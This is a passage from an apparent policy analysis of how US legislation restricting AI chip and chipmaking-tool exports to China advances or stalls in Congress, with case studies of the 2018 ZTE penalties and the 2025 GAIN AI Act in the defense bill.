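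His alternative needs an administration that accepts congressional oversight as legitimate, and he concedes that the bill's drafters probably could not count on one. An expiry date would address his point about inertia, because members would have to vote again to keep the ban, but it would not reassure supporters who doubt that this president would hold back once the ban ended. McGuire, who would ban all AI chip exports to China, would presumably find even S. 4456 too permissive, because it allows H200 sales to any buyer that BIS is willing to certify.

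## Passing a chip export bill on its own

A standalone chip bill has to get through a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee and the Senate floor before it reaches the president. At several of these stages one person can stop it by doing nothing. Unfinished bills also expire when a two-year Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027.

The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the rental of chips over the internet, passed the House in 2024 and again in 2026. Both times it stalled in the Senate Banking Committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Congressional leaders then moved both into the defense bill.

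### From introduction to a committee vote

Any member can introduce a bill, and the chamber then refers it to the committee with jurisdiction. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup. A chair can block a bill without arguing against it by not scheduling one, and the bill's last recorded action then remains the referral. House members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but they need 218 signatures, a majority of the full House, and majority-party members who sign are defying their own leaders.

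Status labels in bill trackers can mislead at this stage. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), dated 16 June, lists the MATCH Act as "Introduced" eight weeks after a House committee approved it. The law firm used the same label for the RESTRICT Act, Gregory Meeks's bill to ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern, with an exception for approved American buyers abroad. Readers have to check the committee's own record of markups to learn whether a chair is holding a bill back.

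A chair who supports a bill can move it through committee quickly. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the latest Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) on 7 April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 two days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*. The MATCH Act took 20 days. The Chip Security Act took ten months, and its markup came a week after the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case gave the bill new urgency.

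Opponents who can't prevent a markup can still weaken the bill. Sponsors often bring a substitute for the whole text that they have already negotiated with the chair, the administration and the affected companies. One such substitute extended the Chip Security Act's main deadline from 180 days to a year. An anonymous website, *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress*, attributes similar changes in the MATCH Act to industry lobbying. Within two weeks of introducing the bill, according to the site, the sponsors dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve chips at very low temperatures, and softened the servicing rules.

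### The House floor

After a committee approves a bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether the House votes on it and under which procedure. For bills with wide support, they usually choose suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments from the floor. To pass this way, a bill needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting.

Lawler moved to suspend the rules and pass H.R. 2683 on the afternoon of 12 January 2026, and the presiding officer postponed recorded votes until later, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. The bill needed 261 votes and passed that day by 369 to 22, according to Plural Policy. Despite this support, it had waited nine months for a place on the floor schedule after a unanimous committee vote.

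The other procedure is a special rule, which leaders normally use for contested bills. The Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, writes a resolution setting the length of debate and the amendments that members may offer. The House has to adopt that resolution before it can take up the bill, and the resolution and the bill each need only a simple majority. The minority party almost always votes against the resolution, so when the majority is narrow, a few majority members who also vote no can block the bill before debate on it begins.

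The MATCH Act might not have needed a rule. The committee approved it 36 to 8, or 82 percent in favor, and the same split in the full House would have exceeded the two-thirds needed to pass a bill without one. But in mid-July, *Tech* (2026), a news item that Sen. Jim Banks' office republished, reported no House action beyond committee approval for either the MATCH Act or the Chip Security Act. By then senators were preparing to put both bills into the defense bill.

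### What the remote access bill would change

ECRA covers exports of chips but not a foreign company's use of them over a network (Akin, *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, 2024). Lawler told the House that this gap lets China "access our tech through the cloud" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the U.S. House of Representatives, adds remote access to ECRA's provisions on licensing, violations and penalties, so BIS could require a license for renting out chips much as it does for shipping them. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person using the internet or a cloud service to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The definition applies only if the secretary of commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

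The bill does not require the secretary to reach that determination. An administration that preferred not to restrict rentals could leave the power unused, so the bill sets no minimum level of restriction. Commerce would have to tell the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees about planned rules, the risk they address and their likely economic effects, but it would not need the committees' approval.

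Cloud companies could reasonably object that the definition is too broad because it includes access on a "negligent" basis. A provider that was careless about who its customers were might break the law without meaning to. The bill partly addresses this by stating that the new definition does not lower the level of intent that prosecutors must prove for a crime, but a provider would still face civil penalties for carelessness.

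BIS meanwhile restricted rentals without the bill, through its November 2026 rule. Data centers with Chinese customers need a license above 12 million units of aggregate TPP, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly 760 H200s. Data centers already above the limit got 90 days to obtain a license. The rule weakens the claim that BIS could do nothing under existing law. A data center operator might still argue that BIS's power over exports does not cover computing services, but the House bill would remove that argument.

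### How the Senate stops a bill

The Senate received H.R. 2683 the day after the House vote and referred it to the Banking Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026, and in mid-November ABC News described it only as a bill that had passed the House. The House passed an earlier version by voice vote on 9 September 2024, and the Senate referred it to the same committee the next day, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*. That bill died when that Congress ended.

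The committee did not have to vote the bill down or give a reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chair opposed it, a company had persuaded him to wait, or the committee had other priorities. The chair's importance became clearer in December, when Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who leads the committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval leaders needed to attach the three chip bills to the defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

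A bill that leaves committee can pass the Senate in two ways. The faster is unanimous consent, in which the leaders ask every office whether it objects. If nobody does, the bill can pass in seconds. Any senator can stop this by placing a hold, which tells the leader that the senator intends to object. The hold may stay private for some time, so outsiders may be unable to tell a blocked bill from one that nobody has tried to pass.

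Without unanimous consent, the majority leader has to use floor time on the bill. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill. The leader files a motion to end debate, waits a day for the vote, and may then face up to 30 more hours of debate. Opponents can force this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, which can take most of a week.

H.R. 2683 might well have had the votes to pass in the Senate. In June 2026 the automated forecasting site 535.fyi's *H.R. 2683 — Remote Access Security Act* projected 71 votes in favor and a 62 percent chance of reaching 60, but its likely range of 49 to 97 votes makes this weak evidence. The Senate had not scheduled a vote, according to the same page, and a leader with nominations and spending bills waiting has little reason to spend a week on one export control bill that might pass in some other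 form.

The December defense text addressed the subject in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. That language requires a license, whereas H.R. 2683 would only allow a license requirement.

### Making companies verify where their chips are

BIS can license 10,000 chips for a data center in Malaysia and a year later have no reliable way to know whether they are still there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's current or recent chief executive at the time, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal. The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, S. 1705.

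As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to Legis1. It also required license holders to report credible signs of diversion or tampering and ordered a one-year study of further safeguards, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3447 (119th) Bill Overview*.

The committee's March 2026 text is looser. It gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip as options.

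Using signals to check a chip's location is the most demanding option. In a typical design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because data moves through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply to a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away, in about 3 milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so a chip moved to Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Kuala Lumpur unless someone steals its key. The method doesn't identify the user, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting the chip in Kuala Lumpur.

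In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, replied in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But Nvidia then weakened the association's objection by announcing on 30 November that cloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reports.

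The committee text also protects companies from impossible demands. It requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. This leads to the opposite objection, that the bill requires too little. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, points out that Commerce could choose "periodic" audits and never require location signals. A data center that knows when inspectors are coming can have the right number of chips in place that day. The quoted text supports this criticism, but it would also let Commerce make the audits random.

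The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. Faisal describes the December version as directing Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might comply by counting its chips.

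### Pressing allies over chipmaking tools

The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) covers the machines that Chinese factories use to make their own chips. Much of this equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the Dutch and Japanese governments still allow some sales that the US government wants to stop. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim led the companion bill, S. 4281, whose first cosponsors included Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation.

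The bill covers advanced etching tools and deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match their lithography controls to American ones. If they did not, the United States would enforce the restrictions itself, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*. It can do this because foreign-made tools depend on American parts and technology, which Washington can bar from machines bound for China.

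The original bill also banned servicing machines already in China. This could matter as much as banning new sales, because lithography tools need regular maintenance and spare parts, and a factory that cannot get them gradually loses output.

China's commerce ministry said the legislation would "severely disrupt" semiconductor supply chains. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington repeated the complaint in July about all three chip bills. Allies have a more direct grievance. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the bill would let Washington decide how much of that business it may keep. Over time, the bill would also give toolmakers a reason to replace American parts.

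Brian Mast answered for the supporters, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), that China cannot make its own advanced chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. This affects the administration's case for selling chips, because if refusing to sell H200s sends Chinese buyers to Huawei, the damage depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Equipment restrictions would limit that number, so chip and equipment controls work better together than either does alone.

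The committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April, after adopting Baumgartner's changes. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered an amendment but withdrew it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

Negotiators weakened the servicing ban before the December text came out. Faisal reports that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, so the executive branch would again decide case by case. The bill kept some of the limits on sales. Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that it was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

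### Can a binding limit pass alone?

One export control bill did become law by itself. President Trump signed the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act (H.R. 1316) on 19 August 2025. It requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on license applications for exports to companies on the BIS Entity List or Military End-User List that are based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The reports cover the applicant, the item and BIS's decision.

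The law leaves BIS free to approve every application, and Congress receives the reports after BIS has decided. The law also doesn't cover a buyer's licenses just because the buyer is on the Defense Department's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies. A complete report could therefore omit some of the sales that most worry Congress.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 22 measures on 22 April 2026, and several that would bind companies or BIS did as well in the votes as one that would only require a report. These votes give little support to the idea that reporting duties can pass alone while binding limits need a larger bill. The table shows some of the measures, along with the Chip Security Act from the month before.

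| Bill | Main effect | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8287 | Report on whether chip controls on China work | 43–0 |
| H.R. 8202 | Ten years to bring cases over export violations | 44–0 |
| H.R. 5853 | Higher civil penalties | 44–0 |
| H.R. 3447 (Chip Security Act) | Location checks on exported chips | 42–0 |
| H.R. 8284 | Presumption of denial for sensitive technology, among other licensing changes | 43–1 |
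| H.R. 8170 (MATCH Act) | Limits on chipmaking tools | 36–8 |
| H.R. 8036 | Lets other departments propose export rules to an interagency board | 25–19 |

The description of H.R. 8284 is based on *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026). The closest vote in the table was on a bill about which departments may propose rules, and that bill would not by itself restrict any sales.

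The distinction could matter in the Senate, where any senator can block a bill from passing by unanimous consent. A report costs exporters almost nothing, so they have little reason to look for a senator who will object, whereas a sales ban can cost them billions of dollars. The technology industry opposed all three bills that ended up in the defense package. But the Remote Access Security Act doesn't fit this explanation well. It would only give the executive branch a power it could decline to use, and only 22 House members voted against the 2026 version, yet it stalled in the Senate twice.

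Congress has also passed binding laws on other subjects as standalone bills. Steptoe's June 2026 tracker of selected AI bills lists only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images within 48 hours of a notice. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of December 2021, also a standalone bill, is closer to chip controls. It bars imports from China's Xinjiang region unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labor. Its supporters still used the annual defense bill (the NDAA) as leverage. Marco Rubio, then a senator, held up votes on amendments to that year's NDAA to demand action on Xinjiang, and the separate bill passed within weeks.

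## Attaching a chip provision to the annual defense bill, and how it gets removed

Members of Congress attach provisions on other subjects to the NDAA because it passes every year. Few other bills that could carry a chip limit are as certain to pass. The fiscal 2025 act was the 64th in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and the fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025. Presidents vetoed the bill for six fiscal years between 1979 and 2021, and Congress still enacted a defense authorization for each of those years.

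Leaders aim to finish the defense bill by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins and many of the previous act's authorities expire, but they usually miss that date. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) reports that the act has been 45 days late on average since fiscal 1977. The fiscal 2025 act was 83 days late, and the fiscal 2026 act was 78 days late. By December, leaders want a vote before members go home for the holidays and, in even-numbered years, before the Congress ends in early January.

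That deadline helps a provision that is already in the agreed text. The fiscal 2027 bill runs to more than 4,000 pages, Shepardson and Freifeld report, and few members will vote against all of it over one clause. If a provision is still in dispute as the deadline nears, however, negotiators can end the dispute by leaving it out.

### Four ways into the bill

A chip provision can first enter the defense bill in the text that the House and Senate Armed Services committees write. When an amendment or language in the House committee's own draft touches another committee's subject, the House committee typically requires a letter from that committee's chair waiving its right to review the bill. Without a waiver, the whole defense bill might have to go to the other committee, which could delay it for weeks. For chip exports, the letter has to come from the chair of House Foreign Affairs, so a sponsor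 who cannot get a markup from that chair gains little by going to Armed Services instead.

The Senate committee does most of its drafting in closed session and then reports an original bill, meaning one that nobody has introduced before. As a result, outsiders often cannot tell who proposed or opposed a provision.

A member can also offer an amendment on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee has sometimes allowed hundreds of amendments to the defense bill, and the House adopts many of them in groups. In the Senate, leaders arrange amendments through unanimous consent agreements, so one senator can block a quick vote on an amendment.

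Sponsors can avoid a separate vote by getting their text into the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that the committee's leaders offer to their own bill. The package's contents can matter even if the Senate never votes on it. In September 2024 Jack Reed and Roger Wicker, the senior Democrat and Republican on Senate Armed Services, filed a package of 93 amendments. The Senate passed neither the package nor its own defense bill that year. The committee's leaders still treated both texts as the basis for talks with the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025).

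The last chance to add a chip provision comes during the final negotiations, when leaders can insert one that neither chamber has passed. The provision doesn't need its own floor vote, but nearly everyone with power over the final text must consent to it.

### Who decides what stays in

Traditionally, each chamber passed its own defense bill and then appointed members, mostly from its Armed Services Committee, to a conference committee. The committee wrote a compromise text, called a conference report, which neither chamber could amend.

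Congress did not hold a conference on the defense acts for fiscal 2022, 2023, 2025 or 2026. Instead, leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiated informally and drafted the result as an amendment to an unrelated bill already moving between the chambers. On 10 December 2025, the House replaced the contents of one such bill, the Senate's S. 1071, with the defense agreement. The Senate accepted it without changes a week later.

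Informal negotiations are faster than a conference and harder to obstruct. Opponents in the Senate can filibuster the steps that set up a conference, which also normally requires each chamber to have passed a version of the bill. The Senate did not do so in 2024. Conference rules restrict negotiators to the matters the chambers sent them, while informal negotiators can add something new. In either process, negotiators can remove a provision without anyone voting to remove it.

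Armed Services leaders are reluctant to include a provision under another committee's jurisdiction unless that committee's leaders accept it. They need the other committee's chair to cooperate, and a fight over jurisdiction in December could delay the whole bill. The chairs of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking therefore have close to a veto over chip provisions, which is why leaders needed Tim Scott's approval in December 2026.

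The Speaker and the Senate majority leader have a similar power because they decide when the final text gets a vote, and either can refuse to bring up an agreement that contains a provision they dislike. Minority leaders have some influence too, since the majority in either chamber may need their members' votes to pass the bill.

The vote margins suggest that this pushes negotiators strongly toward text that both parties can accept. The House passed its first version of the fiscal 2026 bill by 35 votes and the negotiated version by 200. A year earlier the margins were 18 and 141. A chip provision with sponsors from both parties should do well under that pressure, but it can still fail if the White House persuades just one or two of the leaders who must all consent to it.

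The best place to look up what happened to a provision is the explanatory statement that negotiators publish with the final text. The 2018 statement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018) lists dropped items under "legislative provisions not adopted". Each entry describes the provision and records which chamber "recedes", or gives up its position. Some entries include a comment, but few identify who objected.

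A chamber can also recede "with an amendment", which means the provision survives in altered form, sometimes drastically so. In 2018, for example, negotiators turned a Senate requirement for a program to speed up certain security clearances into a report on whether such a program was feasible.

### 2018: export control reform stays, the ZTE penalties go

Ed Royce, the California Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced ECRA as a standalone bill in February 2018. His committee approved it by unanimous consent on 17 April and agreed to seek a House vote under suspension of the rules. The standalone bill went no further, according to LegiScan's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018).

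The House put the reforms into its fiscal 2019 defense bill instead. Royce was the chair who could most easily have objected to the defense bill taking over his subject, but at the first meeting of the conference committee he asked negotiators to keep the reforms, saying they reflected years of his committee's work to replace an expired law (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Royce Highlights Export Control Reforms, Burma Sanctions at NDAA Conference*). President Trump signed the act, with ECRA inside it, on 13 August (Shane and Scheetz, *Export Control Reform Act Paves the Way for Tighter Controls*, 2018).

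In the same negotiations, negotiators removed a Senate provision on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. In April 2018 the Commerce Department had banned American companies from selling to ZTE for seven years because it had broken US sanctions on Iran and North Korea and then misled officials about it. ZTE, which depended on American parts, announced that it was shutting down. On 13 May Trump wrote that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get the company back into business. His administration then agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid a large fine, changed its management and board, and gave security guarantees.

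Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had already won approval in the Senate Banking Committee for a measure to stop the president from easing such penalties, and the Senate's defense bill included it. He and Tom Cotton then drafted a stronger version, printed in Senator Chris Van Hollen's office's *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*. It had several parts:

- No official could modify a penalty on a Chinese telecommunications company for breaking export control or sanctions law until 30 days after the president certified that the company had obeyed US law for a year and was cooperating with investigators.
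- If the administration lifted the ZTE ban before the defense bill became law, the ban would return on the day of enactment.
- Federal agencies could not buy equipment or services from ZTE or its larger rival Huawei, or use loans and grants to pay for them.

The second part was meant to keep the administration from escaping the statute by completing its deal while Congress was still debating the bill. Without it, the statute would have applied only to later changes. Drafters of chip limits face the same problem with licenses that BIS issues before enactment.

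The Senate passed its defense bill, including the amendment, by 85 to 10 in June. The White House's legislative director, Marc Short, said the administration would try to remove the ZTE language during the negotiations, according to Baker Donelson's *Senate Passes Defense Authorization Bill Including Penalties on China's ZTE*. The House bill contained only a narrower restriction on government purchasing. Lincoln Daily News' *Senate passes defense bill, battle looms with Trump over China's ZTE* reported that month that the final act might include only the House's version.

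In mid-July the Commerce Department lifted the ban after ZTE placed the last $400 million of its penalty in escrow. A group of senators wrote to the negotiators asking them to keep the ZTE section and reforms to CFIUS, the interagency committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks (Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Urge NDAA Conferees to Include ZTE Ban* (2018)). The negotiators kept the CFIUS reforms but agreed on 19 July to drop the ZTE penalties. The final act instead restricted the government's own dealings with ZTE and Huawei, which left ZTE free to keep buying American chips.

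Participants gave different reasons for dropping the provision. Congressional sources told Foreign Policy (*Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE*, 2018) that the Congressional Budget Office had counted it as a cost, because restoring the ban would forfeit about $1.3 billion from the fine, and Congress would have had to find that money elsewhere in the budget. One source accepted that the estimate was real but thought Democrats had used it as an excuse, since there were "definitely ways to find mandatory money". Multiple sources also described heavy White House lobbying.

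Marco Rubio, one of the amendment's sponsors, said Republicans had to give way on ZTE to get the administration's agreement on CFIUS. Having lost, he had a motive to describe the outcome as a surrender, but the dates fit his account. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and Republican lawmakers settled the CFIUS terms on a Tuesday, and negotiators dropped the ZTE penalties that Thursday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump’s deal with China’s ZTE untouched* (2018). The budget estimate probably helped justify the decision rather than cause it.

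The sponsors could do little once the conference report was out. Rubio told the Senate on 1 August that he had never opposed a defense authorization before but could not support this one (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, 2018). Van Hollen said the penalties were dropped because the White House wanted them removed and because ZTE had spent $1.3 million on lobbying over a couple of months. The Senate then adopted the report by 87 to 10 (FreightWaves, *Senate sends CFIUS reform act to president*).

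ECRA and the ZTE penalties both dealt with exports to China and had bipartisan support, but they affected the president differently. ECRA gave the executive branch a permanent legal basis for controls it was already running on emergency powers, while the ZTE section would have canceled a deal Trump had made personally with Xi. The chip bills of 2025 and 2026 are much closer to the ZTE section. They could also face the same budget objection, because the government collects 25 percent on H200 sales to China and a ban would end that income.

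### 2025: a first claim for American buyers

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have restricted sales of advanced chips to China less directly than a ban, by requiring chipmakers to serve American customers first. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren filed it as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill in early September 2025.

The text they filed, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country outside three BIS lists made up largely of American allies and partners. For exports to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to "countries of concern", the seller would also have had to certify that it had given Americans the first chance to buy. GAIN used "country of concern" for a country that the director of national intelligence believed was hosting,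 or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries subject to the certification, including China.

Suppose Nvidia had decided to sell 50,000 H20 chips to a Chinese company. The H20's fast memory would have brought it under the act. Nvidia would have had to publish a notice of the price and quantity, then wait at least 15 business days. If American buyers asked for 20,000 chips on the same terms, Nvidia would have had to give them preference, leaving at most 30,000 for the Chinese buyer. BIS would have run an online portal for the notices and let small American orders be combined to match a large one.

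The seller would then have had to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

BIS would have had to deny any application without the certification. The version the Senate later passed kept the right of first refusal and the test for backlogs, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*.

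The backlog test was much stricter than the waiting period. A single outstanding order from an American company would have prevented the seller from certifying, even if that company did not want the chips in the notice. According to the act's opening section, demand far exceeded supply and Americans were waiting many months for the latest chips. If that was true, few sellers could have certified honestly, and GAIN would have been close to a ban for as long as the shortage lasted.

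GAIN would still have left BIS considerable discretion. The agency would have had 90 days to write rules for the certification, including how to measure a backlog, and the act did not define a "comparable" chip. Officials who wanted to allow H20 sales could have decided that a long queue for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did not count. If production caught up with American demand, GAIN would not have prevented the sale of any chip, however powerful. The opening section called for denying licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but only as a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force.

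John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, proposed a slightly tighter version for the House bill in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). Under his amendment, a TPP of 4,800 would be enough by itself to bring a chip under the act. The amendment would also cover products "substantially similar" to those on the control list, and it said the act would not weaken any other license requirement.

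### Supporters, opponents and the Senate vote

Warren said the amendment would keep small businesses and startups from having to wait behind China's technology giants. It was supported by Microsoft and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips and would have gained a legal claim to them ahead of Chinese rivals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, campaigned for it. MacKenzie noted in the group's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a Blackwell-based chip for China that was more powerful than the H20 and the H100.

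Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the act. Nvidia argued that it would restrict global competition and was unnecessary, because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. If Nvidia was right about its customers, it could easily have signed the certification, but it would still have had to publish the terms of its deals. A foreign customer could also have agreed on an order and lost it to an American buyer three weeks later. Brookings also objects that the act would damage the global market for American AI chips and so weaken the lead it was supposed to protect.

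David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans in September to drop the GAIN AI Act. The administration thought the act would undermine a strategy of selling American chips as widely as possible and conflict with recent agreements on sales to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). By then, Senate Armed Services Chairman Wicker had included the text in his manager's amendment.

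The House had already passed its own bill on 10 September by 231 to 196. That bill did not include GAIN, the Chip Security Act or the Remote Access Security Act (Akin, *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions*, 2025). It also omitted Moolenaar's amendment.

On 9 October the Senate adopted Wicker's amendment by unanimous consent and passed the bill 77 to 20. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* describes GAIN as part of a package of noncontroversial amendments, although the White House had been lobbying against GAIN for weeks. Senators never voted on GAIN separately, so the 77 votes are weak evidence of support for it. Any senator could have objected to the package, but that would have endangered dozens of colleagues' provisions. A senator who agreed with Sacks could more easily let GAIN pass and expect the negotiators to remove it.

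### How GAIN came out

They did so in early December. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters outside Speaker Mike Johnson's office in Washington that he had come to answer questions about AI. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that the act was not in the defense bill, citing a person familiar with the text who cautioned that this could still change. White House officials had sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the provision.

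Sacks had been working against GAIN since September, and the House bill had no such provision, so the timing of Huang's visit is not enough to credit him with the removal. It is not publicly known which leader finally refused the provision.

Negotiators released the agreed bill on 8 December without GAIN. On the same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The administration had been weighing that decision while Congress negotiated, and GAIN would have given American buyers a first claim on those chips too. The House passed the bill 312 to 112 on 10 December, and the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on 17 December. Trump signed it on 18 December, the same day Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House.

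GAIN's absence from the House bill does not fully explain its removal, because the FIGHT China Act, which restricted American investment in Chinese AI, quantum computing and other military-related technology, had also passed only in the Senate's version. Days before the final text was released, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* quoted a source who thought GAIN might be dead but was confident about FIGHT. The final text included limits on investment in Chinese technology, MeriTalk reports. Supporters of tougher policy on China therefore got something from the negotiations, as they had with CFIUS in 2018. No participant has confirmed that one provision was traded for the other in 2025.

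### Whether the H200 rule adopted GAIN's principles

Banks has claimed that GAIN's principles went into the H200 rule, and he is partly right. The rule's certifications on delays for American customers and on factory capacity closely resemble GAIN's tests for backlogs and production capacity. The rule also caps total exports of each chip, which GAIN did not do.

But the rule leaves out the right of first refusal, so a seller doesn't have to publish its price or give Americans 15 business days to buy the chips. The customers the rule is supposed to protect may therefore never learn of a sale they would have wanted to match. They have to rely on the seller's certification and on BIS's willingness to question it.

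The rule also contradicts GAIN's opening policy statement, in which Banks and Warren called for the Commerce Department to deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is more than three times that.

Most importantly, GAIN would have bound BIS, whereas BIS can rewrite its own rule. Banks seems to have seen this difference, since he later put similar protections for American supply into the AI OVERWATCH Act.

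### Whether chip limits belong in a defense bill

Opponents of these provisions often argue that the defense bill should be "clean", meaning free of policy on other subjects. During the fiscal 2027 negotiations, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt made this case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), which called for a bill that would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

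The slogan has a good procedural argument behind it. Members who favor a pay raise for soldiers but oppose a chip provision must cast a single vote on both. The Armed Services committees are not responsible for commercial exports, and the final negotiations happen in private. A badly drafted clause can become law because nobody had time to read it closely, and a dispute over it can delay military programs that everyone supports.

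Supporters can reply that chip exports are a defense matter, since the main purpose of the limits is to keep computing power from the Chinese military. They can also point out that Congress passed ECRA, the law under which BIS controls chips today, as part of the defense bill. Royce said his reforms had gone through regular procedure in the House before negotiators took them up. If the defense bill was an acceptable way to give the executive this power, it would be odd to object to using it to limit that power.

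The procedural argument is strongest against a provision like GAIN, which the Senate adopted inside a large package without a separate vote. It is weaker against the Chip Security and MATCH Acts, which the committee of jurisdiction debated, amended and approved in recorded votes. If clean bills were required, many of these proposals would stay in committee, as the Remote Access Security Act did twice, and most would not get a fuller floor debate. The executive would keep its discretion. Tiahrt's concern for the chip industry suggests that some advocates of a clean bill would welcome that result.

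### Signs that a provision is about to be removed

The ZTE penalties and GAIN followed similar paths, and several of the warnings appeared well before the final text.

| Sign | ZTE penalties, 2018 | GAIN AI Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| White House works to remove it | June, about a month before removal | September, more than two months before |
| The other chamber's bill | A weaker provision on government purchasing | Nothing |
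| Conflicting presidential decision | Trump's deal with ZTE, completed in July | H200 sales, under consideration and announced in December |
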